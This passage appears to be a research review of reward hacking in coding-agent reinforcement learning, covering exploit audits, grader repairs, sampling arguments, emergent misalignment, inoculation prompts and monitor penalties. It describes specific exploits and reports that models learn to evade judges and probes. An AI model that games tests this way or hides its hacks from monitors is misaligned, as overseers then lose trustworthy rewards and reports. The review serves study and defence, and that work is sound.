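Cost is unlikely to stop a developer from doing this. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on model calls for all their hardening runs and tests, and used an eight-GPU machine for about 48 hours. Zeng and colleagues estimate $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some judging and review. At $1.65 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $16,500. By comparison, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models.

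### How much an attacker finds

The number of vulnerable tasks an audit finds depends heavily on the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gave two models the same instructions on 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An exploit was a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on further inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8% over three runs. An audit with only Claude Sonnet 4 would have missed more than half of the vulnerable tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 found.

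Both figures are somewhat too high, because a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which a policy wouldn't. Without them, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. But the gap between the models is large with either way of counting, which suggests that developers need to repeat audits as their models improve. Anthropic has also said that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

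Attack agents sometimes write a correct fix instead of an exploit. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that same fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one. A developer who treated every pass as an exploit would tighten graders because they accepted correct work.

Extensive manual repair also leaves exploits behind. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the new version, once without access to the tests and once with it, and found exploits on 23. In one exploit, a security setting that should reject untrusted arguments rejected only the two that the tests used.

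Some weaknesses don't look like shortcuts, so an attack agent may never try them. When Rajan ran an attack agent on scientific tasks, it passed none of the 61 it finished. Rajan also took correct outputs from the reference solutions, damaged them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when "not a number" replaced every location the task had asked for. This kind of fuzzing needs no language model and usefully complements attack agents.

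### Repairs that reject honest work

Each repair makes the grader reject more submissions, some of which may be legitimate. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of a solver model, and the block on loading custom code described earlier went unnoticed for several iterations.

At iteration 11, a fixer happened to test the grader with a typical program, found the problem and narrowed the defence. The grader then accepted 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs and 22% of Opus 4.7's. But sharing repairs between tasks spreads bad ones as easily as good ones. In the next two iterations, the fixer merged repairs from other tasks, where nobody had run that test, and acceptance went back to zero.

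On Terminal-Bench, a solver model checked each repair, but honest passes still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task is to fix a program that trains a simple statistical model. Attackers had faked the signal that training was complete, so the fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with those of a reference. These tests blocked the exploit but also rejected honest solutions that added a standard penalty on large parameters, because the penalty changes the gradients. In the earlier table, too, the versions of the loop that blocked more known exploits on Terminal-Bench accepted less honest work.

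Zeng and colleagues check each repair in three ways. A model reviews whether the repair has weakened a test or changed the task, the grader reruns stored solutions known to be honest, and a new solver attempts the task without help. In an image classifier task, all 11 stored solutions passed after one repair. The new solver then split its program across two files, but the repaired grader copied only one of them. The fixer changed the grader to copy both files and kept its defence against the exploit.

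With these checks, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal-Bench fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%, compared with a fall to 71.2% without them. The checks make hardening somewhat less effective, since attacks with access succeeded 63.1% of the time with them and 57.5% without. Even with the checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate on SETA dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%.

Running a repaired test is a more reliable check than asking a model whether the repair works. In Rajan's study, 65 of 105 tests that a model wrote to block exploits failed on the reference fix, for reasons such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. In one run, a model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan therefore accepts a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the exploit fails it. With this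 rule, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that had passed the original tests in SWE-smith's training data.

### Xiaomi's attack agent

Xiaomi combined several of these methods when training its MiMo models, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. Before the main reinforcement learning run, its engineers collected cases of reward hacking from early experiments and wrote corrected versions, in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning and returns to the task. They added these examples to an earlier stage of training.

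They also checked whether the tests agreed with the task descriptions. A coding agent attempted each task four times. An auditing agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts and compared its judgements with the rewards. The tests might be too weak if a wrong solution passed, or too strict if a correct one failed.

The engineers then ran the attack agent, which started with exploits from the early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files, and searched for new ones. It found many that they had not seen in training. They cleaned up the environments and ran the agent again, repeating this as it exposed more weaknesses, until it could find no successful exploit in any environment.

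The engineers kept auditing rollouts during training, since a changing policy might discover exploits that the attack agent had missed. For many of the coding tasks, a separate model also compared the 16 rollouts of each task. If it confirmed that a rollout had relied on an external or leaked answer, it set that rollout's reward to zero before the training procedure averaged the rewards.

Suppose that of 16 rollouts, four solve the task, four copy a leaked fix and eight fail. Leaving aside Xiaomi's adjustments for quality and length, the weights R − b are:

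| Type of rollout | No correction | All four copies caught | Three of four copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.69 |
| Copy that the model catches | | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| Copy that it misses | +0.50 | | +0.69 |
| Failed attempt | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Training discourages a hack if every copy of it is caught. If one copy escapes, it is reinforced more strongly than it would have been with no correction, because correcting the others lowered the average reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising detected hacks can in this way teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect.

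Xiaomi logged confirmed hacks in under 2% of rollouts, but with about 25,000 rollouts per training step, that could still mean up to 500 per step. The figure excludes hacks that the model missed, and it may also exclude other kinds of cheating, such as special-casing, because the stated rule covers leaked answers.

### General Reasoning's audits

General Reasoning relied more on what the policy did. Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training and then every one to three days during it, with each round covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. For every session they extracted the tool results, the errors and the reason it ended. They then ran four kinds of checks:

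- They looked for results that should never occur, such as a session with two final scores or a reward that isn't a finite number.
- They measured how many sessions each environment lost to crashes.
- They searched for suspicious patterns, including attempts to read the grader's files, git commands that reached past the starting commit, downloads from code-hosting sites and feedback that resembled a reference answer.
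- They looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, and rebuilt the three best submissions in each environment to see what they did.

Zarov and colleagues confirmed each finding in the full logs before changing anything. This work led to 305 fixes across 114 repositories. They called the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many types of problem first appeared in rollouts rather than in code review.

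When developers rely on the policy to reveal exploits, an exploit that appears just after one audit can earn reward until the next. A cheat with a middling score and no recognisable pattern could also get past all four checks. The attack agents in the hacker-fixer loop avoid the first problem because no model trains on their successes. But they make only a few attempts per task, so developers have good reason to use both attack agents and audits of the policy.

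Agents also interfered with the platform itself in 25 of the audited environments. In a capture-the-flag environment, a security exercise where the agent must find a hidden string, this happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Across the environments, agents tried to stop the process that ran their commands, or moved system libraries. Each of these actions ended the agent's own session, and Zarov and colleagues found no case of an agent obtaining login credentials.

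Much of what they fixed was not cheating. In 11 environments the reward was badly designed, for example because it grew with the number of tool calls or because losing earned as much as winning. Another 34 had grading errors or broken tasks, and 49 had faults that ended sessions early. Such faults can distort training too. If a grader runs out of time on a correct solution and returns zero, training treats the solution as a failure. When this happens mainly to long programs, the policy learns to avoid writing them, even when a task needs one.

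## Must every exploit be foreseen?

Attack agents and audits both kept finding exploits that developers had not anticipated, and these findings are one basis for a general argument against hardening. The argument is that a patch rejects only the behavior its author described, but a policy can do far more than anyone can describe. Training samples the policy so many times that even a rare exploit eventually turns up, earns reward and becomes more common. Hardening therefore works only against exploits that somebody thought of in advance, which can never be all of them.

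Suppose the developer of the sorting task discovers the lookup table and adds a check that rejects any `sort_numbers` containing a dictionary. The policy can still store the same answers in a chain of `if` statements, a list of pairs, or a string that the function decodes when it runs. Even if the developer bans each of these, there will be other ways to store the answers.

### An exploit tried once in 100,000 attempts

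The claim about sampling is easy to put into numbers. Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts. If the policy tries some exploit once in 100,000 rollouts on average, the chance that it appears at least once in a given step is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^25,088 ≈ 22%

Over 30 steps, the length of the timeline that Xiaomi published, the exploit has a 99.95% chance of appearing at least once. Over 100 steps it would appear about 25 times on average, and the chance that it never appears is about one in 79 billion. A developer who read 1,000 rollouts before training would have a 1% chance of finding it.

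This assumes that the exploit works on every task. If it works on only one, the policy can find it only in the 16 rollouts it makes each time that task comes up, and the chance that it does so is 0.016% per visit. The policy may well miss a flaw in one rarely repeated task, but it will almost certainly find one in a grader that thousands of tasks share. Developers therefore have the most reason to worry about shared code.

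When the exploit does appear, its weight R − b depends on the other 15 rollouts. The weight is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94, if they all fail, and 1 − 13/16, or 0.19, if 12 of them succeed honestly. A single update with either weight may change the policy very little, so it takes experiments to find out whether a rare exploit becomes common.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Models that rarely cheated at first could discover a loophole and quickly come to rely on it. Runs with more rollouts per problem reached a 50% cheating rate sooner, as the sampling argument predicts. But the initial rate of cheating did not determine when this happened, and some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that rate. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made the cheating worse.

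The delay can vary a lot between flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training in which the reward comes from scoring against written criteria. Different biases in the scoring led to reward hacking as early as step 68 or as late as step 478. Hacking appeared later when the flaw took more exploration to find.

Models don't always learn an exploit that is available to them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them rewrite both. Although cheating was easy, only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to do it during reinforcement learning. The others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. These models still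 almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to within 100 steps. Two reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat.

So the sampling argument is sound for exploits that the policy tries at an appreciable rate, but that rate depends on both the environment and what the model learned earlier, including from a small number of bad examples.

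### Exploits and routes

The premise that a patch rejects only what it describes is much weaker, because some measures work without a list of exploits. Fresh inputs with new right answers defeat every lookup table, including those stored in ways nobody has thought of, because the check tests for correct behaviour, not for tables. If the reference answers never enter the sandbox, no search of its files will find them.

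The developer still has to foresee the weaknesses that whole families of exploits rely on, such as test inputs known in advance, answers the policy can access, or a grader it can edit, but there are far fewer of these weaknesses than exploits.

*Countdown-Code* describes two models that cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the cheating examples, almost always cheated by rewriting the test so that it passed everything. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach and left the test alone. A developer who had seen only the 7B model cheat might have locked the test file, which would not have stopped the 3B model. The paper's measure of real success catches both exploits because it checks the submitted expression against the original numbers and target, whichever file the model changed.

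Zarov and colleagues draw the same lesson from their audits: "Close the property, not the symptom". They had seen agents turn from git history to the network for answers once the history was clean, and a lookup table pass a grader that only renamed variables. They list seven channels through which answers had leaked, from feedback to the model's own memory. The list is short enough to check for every environment, although they compiled it after finding the leaks.

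Fixing an exploit can take much more work than identifying it. The three exploits in the display-configuration task described earlier were independent. As Zhong and colleagues point out, checking that `xrandr` is genuine therefore leaves the other two open. All three rely on a grader that looks for signs of a working display. A better grader might open a browser on the display, show a random pattern and compare screenshots at the three required sizes. The agent could still try to fake the screenshots, but it would have to draw the right pattern at the right size, which is most of what a display does.

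But that test would be useless for any other task. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) say that the exploits in *Terminal Wrench*, their public dataset, are specific to each task rather than to the shared testing software, which makes them harder to patch. This is compatible with the earlier finding that some tricks work on many tasks. Developers can block some exploits across all tasks by isolating the grader, but each weak test needs its own repair, and a collection may have thousands of them.

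### Routes that developers miss

Developers can also recognise an exploit but block only part of it. One of General Reasoning's environments required formal proofs, and its checker kept a fingerprint of the definitions to detect changes. According to Zarov and colleagues, the fingerprint covered only each definition's type, so the policy could rewrite the body undetected.

To see why this matters, suppose the task is to prove that a sorting function always returns a sorted list. The file defines what "sorted" means:

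```
def Sorted (xs : List Nat) : Prop := every number is at most the next
```

The type, `List Nat → Prop`, means only that `Sorted` takes a list of numbers and returns a statement about it. The body, after `:=`, defines that statement. If the policy replaces the body with `True`, every list counts as sorted and the proof becomes trivial, but the fingerprint still matches because the type hasn't changed.

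The developers had clearly thought of altered definitions, since they used a fingerprint to detect them, but they were wrong about which part of a definition determines its meaning. Replacing the whole set of definitions with a trusted copy before checking the proof would have been safer, because it requires no judgement about which changes matter.

In another of their environments, the policy had to reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form, but the build could include the original source file. Keeping answers out of reach would have prevented this, but someone first had to notice that the build had access to the file.

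Foreseeing an exploit is also useless if the grader can't detect it. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy files with `shred`, which overwrites a file's contents several times so that nobody can recover them. The ordinary delete command, `rm -rf`, only removes the file from the directory. It's easy to foresee that an agent might use `rm` instead, but Zhong and colleagues explain that a grader inside the container can't tell the difference, because the file is gone in both cases and the grader has no access to the underlying file system. They conclude that such tasks need a different testing infrastructure. A virtual disk that the grader can read directly would reveal contents that `rm` had left behind, but it wouldn't distinguish one overwrite with random data from several. For that, the grader would also need a log of every write to the disk.

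### The same exploits on harder tasks

An environment may contain exploits even if nobody cheats in it. Thaman tested this by making tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, misleading extra material and more hidden checks. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, hard tasks |
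|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own. With the number of runs Thaman used, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%, so Opus 4.5's rate may not have changed. But the rate rose for all 13 models in the study, which would happen by chance about one time in 8,000 if rises and falls were equally likely.

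Thaman's explanation is that models cheat when the shortcut becomes much simpler than the honest solution. If so, auditing a grader on easy tasks doesn't show that it is safe to use on hard ones. In the sampling calculation, if a harder task raised an exploit's rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, the chance of the exploit appearing in a training step would rise from 2.5% to 22%.

Longer tasks had a similar effect. When Thaman chained steps together, cheating rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm its own result. This suggests that hidden tests, though they block special-casing, may also make an uncertain agent more inclined to look for other shortcuts.

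### When a reward cannot be hacked

A mathematical result bears on whether any imperfect grader could be safe from exploits altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which scores what the developer wants, with a proxy, which is what the policy is paid. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite ways:

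J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards under the two functions. If no such pair of policies exists, a higher proxy reward can never mean a lower true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way around. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room.

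Allowing the robot to act at random breaks this guarantee:

| Policy | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Always cleans the kitchen, and the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now prefers the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards rank policies differently, their weights point in different directions, so a policy with room to vary in every direction can be changed to score higher on one and lower on the other. The result still holds for only those policies that are nearly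 optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

A language model samples its words at random, so it is a stochastic policy. Patches can make its grader unhackable in this sense only if the grader ends up ranking policies exactly as the developer would. The paper suggests limiting the possible policies or the optimisation instead. Isolating the grader limits the policies by removing those that tamper with it, but the remaining policies can still vary continuously, so the theorem applies to them too.

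The result is less discouraging than it sounds. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The definition of hackability also counts reversals that hardly matter, including a policy that scores very well on the true reward and badly on the proxy. The paper's example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and we need not worry that training it on dishes will steer it away from this. Most importantly, a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee but does not show how often a policy will find an exploit.

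*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a weaker definition, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method produces proxies that are not hackable in this sense. This goal is easier to reach, because the developer only has to ensure that training doesn't lower the true reward. It also permits a good deal of cheating. If training raised the share of correct sorting functions from 60% to 70% and the share of lookup tables from 15% to 30%, the true reward would have gone up, so this would not count as reward hacking.

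### Patching against a growing search

A more pessimistic argument is that patching must eventually fail. People write patches at roughly the speed they always have, while developers give training more computing power every year and set longer tasks in richer environments. The number of possible actions grows, and so does the policy's ability to search through them. Each patch makes the remaining exploits harder to find, but as long as some exploit earns more reward than doing the task as intended, a strong enough search will find it.

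Automating the patches only partly solves this problem, because a model can write them faster but someone still has to decide whether a borderline solution counts as cheating. Reliable human judgements of these cases accumulate slowly, while the policy gets a new score from every rollout.

The argument is strongest for tasks with no exact standard of success. When a task has one, some defences, such as secret 128-bit seeds and Freivalds' check on matrix products, don't weaken as the search for exploits grows. They still depend on the grader running as written, and a more capable policy may find new ways to attack it. The argument also concerns a distant limit. The most common problem in General Reasoning's audits was software that sent the reference answer back to the model, which developers can fix without having to keep ahead of the model's search for exploits.

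Zhong and colleagues reply instead that an attack agent of the same generation as the policy, with similar training and abilities, is unlikely to miss exploits the policy would find. Instructing the attack agent to cheat also reduces the number of attempts needed to find an exploit. Suppose the instruction raises an exploit's rate from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 100. The attack agent then needs about 300 attempts to find it with 95% probability, while ordinary rollouts would need about 300,000.

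Their results on Terminal-Bench give this some support. The hacker-fixer loop worked much better there against attacks that a model devised than against those that people devised, which Zhong and colleagues say include creative leaps that agents currently miss. However, the human exploits all took over the grader's tools, so the difference could be due to the type of exploit rather than who devised it.

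The overlap is also incomplete. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that some hacks still occurred during training after Xiaomi's attack agent had stopped finding exploits. Attack agents also go out of date, as Rajan showed by comparing an older and a newer Claude model. Zhong and colleagues accept that developers would have to update the attacker periodically.

Reinforcement learning also changes the policy while the attack agent stays the same. After many updates, the policy may routinely try things that the attack agent would rarely consider. A developer could reduce this gap by using recent versions of the policy as the attack agent, but a model told to cheat may still not try everything it would learn to do for a reward.

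## What happens when an exploit is missed, and what other defences need to know

If attack agents and audits both miss an exploit, the policy may learn to use it. Learning one exploit can make a policy more likely to try others, and in some experiments it has led to misbehaviour unrelated to tests.

### From one exploit to others

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed grader, and one secure grader checks whether a submission really works. Some exploits are trivial, such as putting a particular phrase in a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader computes the expected answer from the same input it gave the submission. On the sorting task, a submission could empty the input list and return an empty list. The reference solution would then sort the emptied list and get the same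 result. The randomized grader shown earlier prevents this by passing the submission a copy, `list(xs)`.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still succeeded in about 25% of cases, but Qwen succeeded in fewer than 5%.

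Fine-tuning on examples of cheating teaches a policy to cheat more directly than finding an exploit by chance during training does. When EleutherAI used reinforcement learning instead, smaller Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The GPT-OSS result still makes the sampling argument in the previous section more worrying, because that calculation assumed a policy tries each exploit at a fixed rate, and missing one exploit may lead the policy to try others more often.

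A policy could also learn, more generally, to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI calls this "reward-seeking". Such a policy might look for exploits in tasks quite unlike those it trained on.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

The best-known evidence of a wider effect is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about some exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it on Anthropic's coding environments, where those exploits worked. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on something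 narrow produces broad misbehaviour.

Three measures reduced the wider misalignment: preventing the hacking, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that hacking was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by roughly 75% to 90%.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with four open-weight models and three exploits. The models usually learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Averaged over six tests, the misalignment rate was 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst runs that used prompts, and 5.7% to 12.8% in the runs where models learned to hack from documents.

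One test accounts for about 11 of those 12.8 points. In that test, a model working as a trading assistant can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading. The model did so 65% of the time. The documents also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't explain all of the misalignment.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and used a patched version of the same environment for comparison. Their misalignment score averages ten measures and runs from 0 to 1. The five runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, well above the runs in the patched environment.

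In all three studies, the models had read about the exploits before they used them. In another experiment, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 discovered exploits for themselves in a varied set of coding tasks. Training made them frequent reward hackers but barely changed their results on Anthropic's misalignment tests. Reading about exploits beforehand may therefore affect whether hacking leads to broader misalignment, although the models and tasks also differed. However, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 as evidence that hacking could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks. Developers can neither assume nor rule out such effects from a missed exploit.

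### What each defence needs in advance

Several defences can still help when an environment contains an exploit that nobody found. They differ in what they require:

| Defence | Must somebody know the exploit in advance? |
|---|---|
| A prompt that permits hacking during training | No, but the policy still learns to hack |
| A prompt that forbids hacking | No, but naming the exploit makes the prompt much more effective |
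| A penalty for hacks that a monitor detects | No, but the monitor has to recognise the behaviour as cheating |
| Gradient routing | No, but the monitor has to detect some related exploit |
| A reward for reporting a flawed task | No, but the policy has to notice the flaw |

### Permitting hacks

An inoculation prompt permits hacking during training, so a rewarded hack is consistent with being a helpful model. If the instructions forbade hacking, each rewarded hack would also reinforce disobedience. The developer removes the prompt after training.

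The permission to hack can be general. One of the prompts that Jose and Stastny used told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The resulting models hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they trained Olmo 7B with six prompts. On two of their tests, runs with inoculation prompts showed the highest misalignment. They made only one run per prompt, so chance could explain some of this.

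Permission also does little to stop the hacking itself. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, inoculation prompts gave only modest protection against hacking once removed, and the results varied widely between runs. Models in the AISI experiment learned to hack fastest when the prompt encouraged it. This defence therefore makes most sense when the developer expects to miss some exploits and mainly wants to stop the hacking from spreading into other behaviour.

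Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model then described hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A model's stated views on hacking are evidently a poor guide to how it will generalise from learning to hack.

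### Forbidding hacks that the prompt doesn't name

A developer can forbid cheating without knowing how a policy might cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how well this works. It added an `admin/` folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Software in the sandbox recorded every access to those files, so the researchers didn't need a judge to decide whether an agent had cheated.

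They ran five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific ones. The vaguest said only that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin/` |
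|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column of figures is the relevant one for an unknown exploit. The general warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but with fewer than 90 runs per condition, the increase could be chance. Naming the type of exploit worked far better, but a developer who can do that could probably also remove the files.

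Some of this behaviour was fairly innocent when there was no warning. In one run, Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The first column therefore probably overstates deliberate cheating. The later columns miss any cheating that didn't touch the planted files.

A prompt that names an exploit can also fail the same way a narrow patch does. In one GLM-5.2 run, the prompt prohibited reading the contents of `admin/`. The model had already run the scripts there, and it reasoned that this might be allowed because the prompt mentioned only reading.

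Results for one kind of exploit don't predict results for another. Roth and colleagues also compared four of the models on *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* sample. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often of the four, yet cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*. Planting a known exploit is therefore a weak test of whether a policy would use an unknown one.

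*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark, gives similar results outside programming. It hides solutions and program bugs in three puzzle games. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate of all five models tested but did not eliminate it.

These experiments used finished models, but training can override a prohibition. The AISI researchers described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but all four still learned to do so.

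### Penalising what a monitor catches

A monitor is a program that checks rollouts during training and flags suspected cheating. The developer can subtract a penalty from a flagged rollout's reward or exclude the rollout from the update. Xiaomi's zeroing of confirmed hacks is a version of this defence.

*Steering RL Training* shows what a perfect monitor can do. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved programming problems that were graded by calling a function named `run_tests()`. A submission could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The untrained model did or attempted this in 0.09% of its answers. When trained without a monitor, the model found the exploit in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and the finished models hacked about 79% of the time. With a monitor that used the true labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. *Mitigating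 Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) adds a medical environment and reports that the best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole.

Outside an experiment, nobody has the true labels. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) therefore tested two realistic monitors that had no information about the loophole. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, trained on data from other tasks. The other was a larger language model given a general description of reward hacking. They made ten training runs with each monitor, and with a simple penalty, the policy still hacked in most runs.

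The rewards in this experiment show how accurate a monitor has to be. Passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged rollout loses 3. Suppose the monitor is right with probability q on both hacks and honest work, and that honest attempts always compile and pass the tests with probability s. The average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − 3q

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q)

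Honest work therefore earns more reward than hacking when q > 1 − s/2, where q is the monitor's accuracy and s is the success rate of honest attempts. The policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking began to rise sharply, so the monitor needed to be right more than 82.5% of the time. With 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25. If honest attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, the monitor would need more than 95% accuracy.

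Easier problems also reduced hacking without any monitor. On an easier set, 60% of runs learned to hack, compared with all runs on the standard set. This fits evidence from earlier experiments that models cheat more when honest success is hard.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

The calculation treats the monitor's accuracy as fixed, but a penalty favours hacks that escape detection, as the earlier example of copied fixes showed. In the worst case, the policy keeps cheating but the monitor stops flagging it, so the developer loses both the defence and the evidence that anything is wrong.

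Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% over the first three runs. Three other judges that played no part in that training became about 30% to 34% less accurate on the same work, so replacing the judge afterwards would not have solved the problem. Hacks that fooled the judge were more likely to come with reassuring explanations, and the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. With the probe, the policy first produced hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Later, the policy's internal activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score.

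But the amount of concealment depended on the design. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as the realistic ones, even though some realistic ones were more accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to learn. Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training. Screening with the probe prevented the shift in activations, although in some runs the policy still hacked in ways the probe missed.

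Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking at all. Large penalties suppressed it better but made evasion more likely. In the harshest setting, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Using these lessons, the researchers improved the monitors in two other environments. In a medical one, where the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both monitors reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, which rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge cut invented facts by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut them by only 9. These results come from one small model, and no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat. The results support using monitors alongside hardening and keeping at least one good detector out of the reward.

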